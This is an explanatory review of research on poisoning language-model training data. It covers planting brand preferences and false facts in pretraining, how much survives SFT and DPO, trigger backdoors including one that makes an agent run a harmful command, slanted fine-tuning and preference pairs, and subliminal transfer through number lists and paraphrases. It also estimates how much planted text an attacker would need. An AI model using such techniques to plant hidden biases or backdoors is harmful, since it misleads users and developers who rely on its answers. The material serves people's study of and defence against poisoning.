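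Surprisingly, DPO's training data contains almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories where the pick differs. The better answer named the picked brand first in three pairs, and the worse answer did so in one. Tulu's data was about as sparse. The models could hardly have learned to prefer Brooks from so few examples, though the search could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

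The picked brand was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories, so DPO strengthening that second choice doesn't explain most of the picks. The change also went beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

### Whether judge models pass on their taste

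Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the AI models that help judge which answers are better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers in Tulu's preference data. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favoured, DPO moved Tulu's pick towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14).

This is only partial evidence. Parikh questioned the current GPT-4o, but an August 2024 version had rated the data. The two Olmo models showed no such effect. Qwen 3 32B wrote the better answers in half of their preference pairs, and DPO moved their picks relative to Qwen's favourites by −4 and +3 points, with both intervals including zero. This was a weaker test of the idea, though, because Olmo's data has no single judge.

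Preference data can change a model's behaviour without openly referring to that behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers selected a subset of ordinary preference pairs, and DPO on that subset strengthened a chosen trait in several unrelated models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect for the tendency to agree with users. In its results for published models, however, several measures of that tendency rose during DPO in Olmo 3 7B, while most fell in Tulu 3 8B. A poisoner might exploit this effect, but the results Parikh reports can occur without one.

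### What frequency explains

Word frequency partly explains which brand a model names, since people presumably write more about market leaders, but it predicts the answer poorly on its own. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. More common words tended to get more answers, with an average correlation of 0.30. But in all but 14 categories, the models' favourite was a less common word than another of their answers. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot took 92% of the answers for vegetables and potato less than 1%.

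Word counts are a crude test of the counting model, which concerns texts that make the comparison in question. A recipe that mentions potatoes isn't an example of someone naming a vegetable. Nobody has counted the relevant texts for brands. Still, Parikh also found that the favourite got 63% of answers, whereas answering in proportion to word frequency would have given it 12% on average. Because models concentrate on a favourite, a small amount of planted text might change the usual answer where two brands are nearly tied and have no visible effect where one is far ahead.

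A brand's fame is a poor predictor of whether models recommend it. Malthouse and colleagues compared recommendations with brand salience, a standard marketing measure that they used for popularity, and found little systematic relationship except for cruises. Even among cruise lines, the models recommended Viking prominently and almost never recommended Disney Cruise Line, which had a much higher salience score. Search interest predicted the recommendations best, followed by the volume of online conversation, while advertising spending and Wikipedia page views added little. The link with online conversation is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the amount of text about a brand having some influence. Familiarity matters even less when the prompt describes the products. In Chu and Hou's experiments, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and the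 brand name explained 1.2%.

Planted text could therefore make a model recall a brand more easily without making the model recommend it. Text that openly recommends the brand seems more likely to work, because base models complete a sentence differently when it gives advice. Preference optimisation might then weaken a planted preference for a market leader such as HP and strengthen one for a specialist brand. Parikh did not test poisoned models, so this is speculation. His results do show that an unpoisoned model's recommendations already differ from what is most common, so there is no obvious neutral answer to compare a suspicious one with.

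## Experiments that poison pretraining, and what survives post-training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues became the first to poison a language model's pretraining data, turn the model into a chatbot with clean post-training, and measure how much of the poison's effect remained. The chatbots still favoured the planted products and false facts. In 2026, Graf and colleagues repeated this part of the work with smaller models and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models they tested. The implications for commercial models, which are far bigger and train on far more text, depend on why the two results differ and on whether the amount of poison needed grows with the corpus.

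### A hundred comparisons in one corpus

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and randomly picked one product from each pair as the target, for example Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. They also chose 50 factual comparisons and always made the wrong answer the target, so they planted claims, for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest and that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

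GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, each with one answer that favoured the target and one that favoured the alternative. The researchers planted 40 of the questions with the answers that favoured the target and kept the other 10 for testing. They formatted the planted text as chats between a user and an assistant, using the chat formats of five existing models. They avoided the format they later used in post-training, because a real attacker would not know it.

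The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The paper does not state how the researchers divided it among the comparisons, but the number of models is a strong clue. They list 105 saved models, covering five sizes, three stages of training and seven poisoning settings. Their gibberish backdoor, tried at four poison rates, accounts for four settings, and their two other backdoors account for one each. That leaves one setting for all hundred comparisons, so each presumably got about one million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

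Post-training consisted of SFT on two public datasets, one of helpful conversations and one chosen for safety, followed by DPO on the same two. After both stages, the poisoned models favoured the target more often than the clean baseline did, for both products and facts. The researchers plotted the shifts on a scale of 0 to 25 percentage points but gave no exact values. They saw no clear pattern by model size and suggest that undertraining may have hidden one, since they used only about 5% of the full training dataset. Their largest model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained version.

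The effect also appeared in at least some written answers. When the researchers asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot whether Texas is larger than California, it answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states. But they picked this example by hand and measured the overall effect only through probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training. They published no preference scores from before post-training, so readers can't tell how much of the effect it removed. They also tried to make models comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the poison. In the final version, they concluded that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour. Similarly,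 a small shift in a preference after post-training could be what remains of a large one, or all that the model ever learned.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues measured the preference at both stages. They used three of the hundred comparisons, pairing Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus and Pfizer with Moderna, with the first of each pair as the target. They trained a separate model for every combination of comparison, poison rate, text format and model size, so each model's whole poison budget went to one comparison. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 40 tokens per weight, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest. Post-training was SFT on chat and safety examples from Olmo 3's data, without DPO.

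At 1.3 billion weights and a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the poisoned models scored 71.5% before SFT and the clean baseline scored 52.5%, a shift of 19.0 points. After SFT, the shift was 2.6 points. Retention was therefore 2.6 / 19.0, or 14%. The table gives the shifts before and after SFT, in percentage points, for planted text with the labels "User" and "Assistant":

| Model size (weights) | Poison rate 0.001% | Poison rate 0.01% | Poison rate 0.1% | Retention at 0.1% |
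|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

Before SFT, the highest poison rate shifted the preference by 19 to 21 points at every model size. At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more. After SFT, less of the shift remained in larger models, and raising the poison rate made little difference there. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

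Shifts this small are close to the limit of what the test can detect. With three comparisons of 20 questions each, one extra win changes the result by 1.7 percentage points, unless the researchers averaged over repeated tests. They report no margins of error, so the difference between 4% and 14% is too uncertain to interpret. However, the shift after SFT was positive in all 15 combinations in the table, which would be surprising if no effect had remained. These results are not independent, because models of the same size share a baseline.

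A developer could easily filter out text with the labels "User" and "Assistant". Graf and colleagues therefore also tried the labels "Q" and "A", and plain questions and answers with no labels. Before SFT, all three formats worked about equally well, with shifts of 17 to 21 points at the highest poison rate. Retention varied much more:

| Model size (weights) | "User" and "Assistant" | "Q" and "A" | No labels |
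|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 40% | 45% | 51% |
| 150 million | 28% | 24% | 40% |
| 260 million | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 709 million | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 11% | none |

The effect of text without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, lasted best in the two smallest models and worst in the three largest. At 1.3 billion weights, the shift fell from 18.2 points to −0.3 after fine-tuning. However, the researchers tested each base model in the format of its own poison and each fine-tuned model in the chat format from SFT. Some of the loss may therefore come from the change of format rather than from forgetting, and this could affect unlabelled text the most. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original formats as well would help separate the two causes.

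### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of persistence. The 7.4-point shift in the smallest of Graf and colleagues' models would count as persistent by Zhang and colleagues' definition, even though SFT had removed more than half of the effect. Testing whether any effect remains can lead to a more alarming conclusion than measuring its size, even when the results are similar.

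Model size cannot be the whole explanation. The two papers tested models in overlapping size ranges, with 604 million and 1 billion weights in one and 709 million and 1.3 billion in the other. If fine-tuning erased preferences from larger models, Zhang and colleagues should have seen the effect disappear well before 7 billion weights.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues used about a million poisoned tokens for each comparison, if they divided the total evenly. At the same overall poison rate, Graf and colleagues used 28 million for a single comparison in their second-largest model and 52 million in their largest, yet little of the effect survived.

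The variety of the planted text might matter more. Zhang and colleagues planted 4,000 different questions in five chat formats, while Graf and colleagues used only 40 questions per model. At about 50 tokens per question and answer, each of the 40 texts would have to appear about 26,000 times to fill 52 million tokens. Chang and colleagues found that models forget exact copies faster than paraphrases, so this repetition could have made the preference easier to remove.

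Repetition doesn't explain why larger models lost more of their shift. At the lowest poison rate, the largest model trained on each text about 260 times and kept 21% of its shift. At the highest rate, the smallest model trained on each text about 1,300 times and kept 40%.

The two groups also used different post-training data, and neither tested the other's. DPO is unlikely to explain the difference in their results, because Graf and colleagues didn't use it and still lost most of the effect, while Zhang and colleagues measured an effect both before and after DPO. DPO might even strengthen some preferences, since it greatly changed which brands Parikh's unpoisoned models picked.

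Post-training can greatly weaken a planted behaviour by directly contradicting it. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples in which German questions received English answers, and the backdoor almost stopped working. The SFT data in the preference experiments probably didn't contradict the planted preference this directly, since general chat and safety examples rarely compare Boeing with Airbus. Perhaps SFT weakened the preference by changing how the models answer questions in general, but neither group tested this.

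A backdoor can survive ordinary post-training much better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a planted rule that made a model run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The attack counted as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate for a 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate rose with model size, from 13% at 600 million parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

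The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Preferences show the opposite trend. This may be because clean post-training never includes the trigger, so a model has little chance to unlearn what follows it, but does include many ordinary questions that bring out a preference.

The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that the preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues lasted because they were planted as chats. In a model with 4 billion weights, the success rate was 93% with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose and 3% with chats that demonstrated it. The researchers think prose teaches the model something like a fact, which it can apply in any format, whereas a chat teaches a pattern of response that later chats overwrite.

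The unlabelled text Graf and colleagues used still consisted of a question followed by an answer. Neither group planted plain prose, such as a review saying that HP printers are more reliable. If preferences behave like that backdoor, a planted review could have a longer-lasting effect than anything they tested.

The method of measurement probably contributes less. Both groups compared the probabilities of mirrored answers, but Graf and colleagues had 60 test questions while Zhang and colleagues had 500 about products, so Zhang's averages should be less noisy. GPT-4o wrote both the planted questions and the test questions for Zhang and colleagues, and the two sets may have been similar enough for the preference to carry over more easily than it would to real users' questions.

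The remaining plausible reasons are the variety of the planted questions, their format and the post-training data, but all three are guesses. At least one should be testable. Zhang and colleagues planned to release their 105 models, and someone could apply Graf and colleagues' SFT recipe to the poisoned base models and see whether the preferences disappear.

### Whether the number or the share of planted texts matters

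The amount of text a poisoner needs may depend on the size of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for their gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001% of tokens, so their results don't show whether such low rates would also shift preferences. The most thorough test of whether corpus size matters, by Souly and colleagues, also used backdoors.

Across the 72 models, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the gibberish backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Experiments with the language-switching backdoor varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

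Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors and left open whether other behaviours need more data. If preferences worked the same way as those backdoors, poisoning would become easier as models grow, because the corpus would offer more places to plant text while the amount required stayed the same.

The counting model suggests why planting a preference might differ from planting a backdoor, since planted comparisons have to compete with honest ones. Almost nobody but the poisoner uses a backdoor's trigger phrase, so planted text makes up nearly all the text containing it, however large the corpus is. The poisoner then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association.

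A poisoner trying to shift a model's preference has to compete with the honest comparisons in the corpus, which increase as the corpus grows. If they double when a developer doubles the corpus, the poisoner has to plant twice as much text for the same effect.

Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives an obsolete 19th-century name. When Michael then asked about other subjects, at most 10% of the answers had a 19th-century style. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users receive current bird names raised that share to 72% in one model and 77% in another, while the share for other users stayed low.

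They suggest that the clean examples help a model link the old-fashioned style to the name Michael instead of to the subject of birds. This cannot help someone who wants every user to get the slanted answer. Honest comparisons of printers provide no useful contrast for a preference that has no trigger, because they give different answers to the same question.

Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this reasoning, although they did not design the experiment for it. Their larger models trained on more text, so a large model at a low poison rate received about as many planted tokens as a small model at ten times that rate. The shifts are again before and after SFT:

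| Planted tokens, approximately | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model, at a tenth of the poison rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million | 9.5 → 5.5 | 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 |
| 560,000 | 150 million | 16.0 → 5.3 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 709 million | 17.6 → 2.7 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 1.3 billion | 18.7 → 3.3 |

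Before SFT, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share of the training data does. In three of the four rows, the shifts in the two models differ by less than two points, even though the shares differ tenfold. The last two rows are weak evidence for this, because the shift levels off near 20 points. When the share was held at 0.001%, the shift nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. After SFT, model size matters more than either token count or share, and the larger model in each row retains much less of the effect.

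So before post-training, these preferences behaved more like backdoors than the counting model predicts. One likely reason is that the corpus had little honest text to counteract the planted text. Even the smallest dose, 26,000 tokens, was equivalent to about 500 short comments on a single pair of brands, and the whole corpus of 2.6 billion tokens may contain very few honest comparisons of Citroën and Renault. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the extra honest text in their training data.

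A corpus of several trillion tokens is about a hundred times larger than any that Graf and colleagues used, and it presumably contains about a hundred times as many honest comparisons. A fixed number of planted texts that outnumbered the honest ones in the small corpus could be a minority in the large one. A poisoner might therefore need to plant enough text both for the model to learn the claim and to outweigh what other people have written. A little-known brand has little other text to outweigh, so a fixed number large enough for the model to learn the claim might be sufficient. For Boeing and Airbus, the planted texts' share of all comparisons would matter more. This is a prediction from a simple model, and an experiment could test it by holding the planted text constant while adding honest comparisons.

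Results from continual pretraining are compatible with this idea but don't confirm it. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), false claims contradicted facts that the models had already learned, and the models gave more false answers as the poisoned share of the text rose. A higher share usually also means a higher number of poisoned texts, so either could be the cause. When all of the text was poisoned, a visible change appeared after about 100,000 tokens. But even at shares of 90% and 100%, the models gave the planted answer only 55% to 64% of the time, and their other answers were correct or ambiguous. The poisoned share of a web corpus would be far lower.

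In a large corpus, a poisoner would need to plant far more text if the effect depends on the poison's share of the corpus than if it depends on the number of planted comments. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 short comments. Graf and colleagues' largest model shifted by 11.2 points before SFT with 520,000 planted tokens, or about 10,000 comments. If the effect depends on the number, 10,000 might also be enough for the trillion-token corpus. Both figures count only comments that reach the corpus.

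Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were also much longer than comments. They totalled 420,000 tokens, as much text as about 8,400 comments, so it is unclear whether 250 short comments would have worked. Even 10,000 comments would achieve little if post-training removed four fifths of the effect, as SFT did at that dose in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

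## Poisoning fine-tuning and preference data, openly or indirectly

Post-training datasets are smaller than web text, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of them, and less training follows that could remove it. In one early experiment, 52 slanted examples were enough to change how a model wrote about Joe Biden. The poison doesn't have to mention its target, because a model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers that another model wrote. The main obstacle for a poisoner is getting access to the data.

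### Who can reach the data

Outsiders can reach this data too, not only the contractors who write or rate answers. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers also download public datasets to cut costs. A poisoner could publish a useful dataset with slanted examples mixed in and wait for developers to adopt it. Some projects rely on volunteers, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) says they can sign up anonymously.

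Attackers can also poison preference data through feedback from ordinary users. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset in which Reddit votes determine which of two answers is labelled better. Anyone with a Reddit account could have influenced the dataset. A developer that trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its own chatbot would let its users influence the model in a similar way.

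Much of the data now comes from other models. Feng, Springer and colleagues note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that language models write training examples, filter web text, label preference pairs and judge answers. If one of these models has a bias, planted or accidental, it may pass it on to the model being trained.

Post-training datasets are tiny compared with web text. Alpaca, the assistant that Yan and colleagues poisoned, had 52,000 training examples, so 0.1% of its data was 52 examples. But developers can keep such a small dataset private and check it by hand. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that getting access to this data is a significant obstacle for an attacker.

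### Slanted example answers

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes AutoPoison, an attack that made models mention McDonald's. The researchers replaced 1% to 10% of the answers in a dataset of 52,000 question-answer pairs with answers that included the brand name. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an early family of open models, on this data and tested them on about 15,000 new questions. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the poison rate rose, and larger models were more susceptible.

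A poisoned model can mention a brand without recommending it. One such model put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it gave the example that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain.

The researchers also tried a rare restaurant name, a web link and an invented brand called Snake Emporium. The invented brand had the largest effect, which fits the idea that little-known targets are easier to promote. Llama 2, the newest of three models of similar size, was the most robust at poison rates up to 5%.

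Yan and colleagues changed what a model wrote about a particular subject. They wanted it to answer questions about Joe Biden as if each ended with an instruction to describe him negatively, and to answer other questions normally. They loosely call this a backdoor, but the question's subject takes the place of a trigger, so an ordinary user who asks about Biden's health care plan can get the slanted answer.

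They replaced 520 of Alpaca's examples, or 1%, with questions about the chosen subject and negative answers to them. They then asked 200 new questions about it and had ChatGPT classify the answers. The table gives the percentage of negative answers from the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Subject | Clean baseline | Clean model told to be negative | Negative answers planted on random questions | Negative answers planted on the subject |
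|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 32.0 |

The poison worked better than openly instructing the clean model to be negative. This partly reflects how poorly Alpaca followed instructions, since the stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers reached 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% when given the same instruction. Adding the same questions with ordinary answers changed almost nothing, so the slant came from the poisoned answers rather than the extra examples about the subject.

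The model's responses were hardest to shift on abortion and easiest on OpenAI. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed the model to far more text about abortion, which made its existing position harder to override. The counting model predicts the same effect for planted web text, but three subjects are too few to confirm it.

Much less poisoned data was enough to turn many answers about Biden negative. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52 examples, 40% were. Poisoning more than 1% of the data didn't increase the effect, probably because some questions ask for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements and leave little room for criticism. The attack also worked on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. After Yan and colleagues poisoned it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for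 a clean model.

GPT-4 rated the quality of the poisoned model's slanted answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's answers. Yan and colleagues still found the bias hard to spot without checking other sources.

In both experiments, the researchers tested the models straight after fine-tuning, so they did not measure whether the slant would last through further training. Developers often apply preference optimisation next, which could weaken or strengthen the slant.

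### Poisoned answer pairs

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the preference data as well. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The scores imply a probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. If enough training pairs mark the answer that praises Coca-Cola as the better one, praise for Coca-Cola starts to raise the score.

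In each of three rounds, the assistant wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. This method can make a rare behaviour common. If 5% of an assistant's answers praise Coca-Cola, the chance that at least one of 32 answers does so is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A reward model that favours such praise will then select it for most prompts.

In attacks that used no trigger, the researchers tried six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and the antifa movement. They planted praise or criticism of each in two public datasets, which gave 24 combinations. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of the Reddit dataset and 4.6% of the other, which contains conversations with an assistant. They also added poisoned answers to the SFT data, at 5.1% and 2.3% of examples.

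An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers after the third round. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the assistant praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question. In five of the attempts to plant criticism, it criticised the target in 3% of its answers or fewer.

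Users would notice at once if an assistant praised Shell in almost every answer, so it would be a poor advertisement. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive. A seller would want the praise to appear only when someone asks about fuel, which is closer to what Yan and colleagues achieved with Biden.

The two poisoned stages also depended on each other. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned assistant's answers, it seldom picked those that mentioned the target unless most of the answers did. Clean preference data might therefore suppress a slant that came from SFT, which would hinder a poisoner who can reach only one of the two datasets.

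*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models on the same kind of attack, this time using DPO. The researchers altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. But they also ended each poisoned prompt with a trigger, the question "What do you think?", so the experiment planted backdoors.

The effect of the poisoning varied widely between models. With the trigger present, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 14B mentioned the target rose by 72 to 84 percentage points, depending on the target. For Yi 1.5 9B, the average rise was 0.7 points. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose by 86 points when the target was Trump but only 6 points when it was Tesla. Size did not explain the differences, since larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

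The choice of trigger mattered just as much. When Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode", Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 94 points instead of 6. An odd phrase is presumably easier for the model to distinguish from ordinary text. We can therefore infer little from these figures about poisoning that uses no trigger. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models behaved almost normally, and the average change was less than 2 points in 19 of the 22.

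### Data that never names the target

All of these attacks leave evidence in the data. A reviewer who searched the examples for McDonald's or Biden would find far too many mentions, all with the same slant. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a form of influence that leaves no such evidence. In subliminal learning, as they called it, one model passes a trait to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait.

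Feng and colleagues describe the best-known version of the experiment:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They give it short lists of numbers and ask it to continue them. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
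4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student's rate of choosing owls rose by 48 percentage points, according to the summary of the original result in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

Fine-tuning on numbers does not itself cause such a change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a similar experiment with cats and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model chose cats in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on number lists from a teacher with no instruction, and 91.1% after training on number lists from a cat-loving teacher.

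### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from an observation about the probability that a model gives answer *a* to question *q* under a system prompt *s*. Its logarithm is approximately the product of two vectors, which are lists of numbers:

log p(*a* | *q*, *s*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*q*, *a*)

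The vector φ(*s*) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(*q*, *a*) depends only on the question and the answer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Roughly 10,000 entries are enough for a good approximation, so the many possible system prompts can push a model in only a limited number of independent directions.

One of these directions corresponds to loving owls. It is the difference *v* between φ for the owl instruction and φ for no instruction at all. The effect of the instruction on any particular answer is then

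log p(*a* | *q*, *s*) − log p(*a* | *q*) ≈ *v* · ψ(*q*, *a*)

This number is large and positive for the answer "I really love owls" and close to zero for a list of numbers. If the owl-loving teacher wrote the list, the value tends to be slightly above zero, because a model's own answers are, on average, at least as probable under that model as under any other.

These small differences compound. If the owl instruction makes each list 1% more probable, it makes a dataset of 10,000 lists about 10⁴³ times more probable (1.01 to the power of 10,000). The whole dataset therefore fits an owl-loving model far better than a neutral one, even though no single list reveals the teacher's preference.

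Fine-tuning makes all of the lists more probable at once. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes of the same title that this moves the student's default behaviour (φ for no instruction) towards the sum of all the ψ vectors. That sum points partly in the direction *v*, so the student ends up behaving as if someone had told it to love owls. The argument relies on the working hypothesis that fine-tuning hardly changes ψ, and the whole account only approximates what happens inside a model.

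It does make a prediction that Aden-Ali and colleagues could test. Ordinary preference data should contain many pairs that happen to lean slightly towards any given trait, so someone could plant the trait just by choosing which pairs to keep. For a pair with better answer *a*⁺ and worse answer *a*⁻, the score is

*w* = [log p(*a*⁺ | *q*, *s*) − log p(*a*⁻ | *q*, *s*)] − [log p(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log p(*a*⁻ | *q*)]

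The first bracket measures how much a model prefers the better answer with the system prompt, and the second measures this without it. A high score means the system prompt strengthens the preference. In one test, the system prompt told the model to answer in Spanish, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs from a dataset that contained no Spanish. A model trained on those pairs answered in Spanish.

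A poisoner using this method would not have to write anything. Every pair could be genuine and honestly rated, so a reviewer reading them one by one would find nothing false. A search of the whole dataset might still reveal the trait, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a way to recover the hidden instruction from selected pairs. The same mechanism might also explain how a judge model could pass on its brand preferences.

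Poisoning doesn't always plant the intended preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes come to prefer something similar but not identical to the teacher's favourite. If the same happens with brands, an attempt to promote HP could promote Canon instead.

### Preferences in faithful paraphrases

Many developers train chatbots on text that another model has rewritten, while few use lists of random numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal, and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the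 paraphrases.

They compared each student with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no favourite animal. These are the increases in how often the student named the animal:

| Animal | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the owl, the main example in the original experiment, was not one of them. Nobody can yet predict which preferences will transfer well.

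The researchers then had the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrase sentences that insult dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. For eagles, the increase was 12.8 points. A second model found softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, so softening probably doesn't explain the increases. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference for the animals did not increase.

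A model that paraphrases web pages before pretraining might therefore add a preference of its own, and Graf and colleagues showed that paraphrasing also keeps most planted claims about companies. However, Gisler and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and only animals, and they had no people check the paraphrases.

Filtering the data may not stop this. Draganov and colleagues (2026) report that a preference planted through a model's outputs can survive many data-level defences. Feng and colleagues build on their paper.

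### When the two models must match

In the experiment with number lists, Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest why in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. The link between owls and certain numbers may be a meaningless accident of a particular model's weights, which only another copy of that model would share.

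Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the link if it depended on something the model had learned, such as an association between cats and the number nine, but strengthen it if it depended on accidents in the weights, because noise adds more of them. The transferred preferences became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times in Llama 3.1 8B. They don't claim that such accidents are the only cause.

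Later work has found exceptions to the rule. Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer of number-list preferences between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed between models of different sizes and families when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token. A poisoner who can only supply text could not use that method, because text records only the tokens the teacher picked.

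Selected preference pairs are the clearest exception. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that their effect carries over to other model families, which fits their theory if ψ is similar across models. Ordinary prose may contain more features that different models share than lists of numbers do.

A poisoner using number lists or paraphrases would therefore do best to target developers who build on a popular open model, since anyone can download a copy to use as the teacher. Outsiders usually can't get the base model behind a commercial chatbot, but its developer could still pass on a bias accidentally by training one model on the outputs of another with the same base. Poisoning with selected preference pairs would not require access to the same base model.

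### How the training method changes the effect

The same poisoned data can have a strong effect or none, depending on how the developer trains on it. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The fine-tuned model named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, but 87% of the time when they used the most restricted form of a method that needs less compute.

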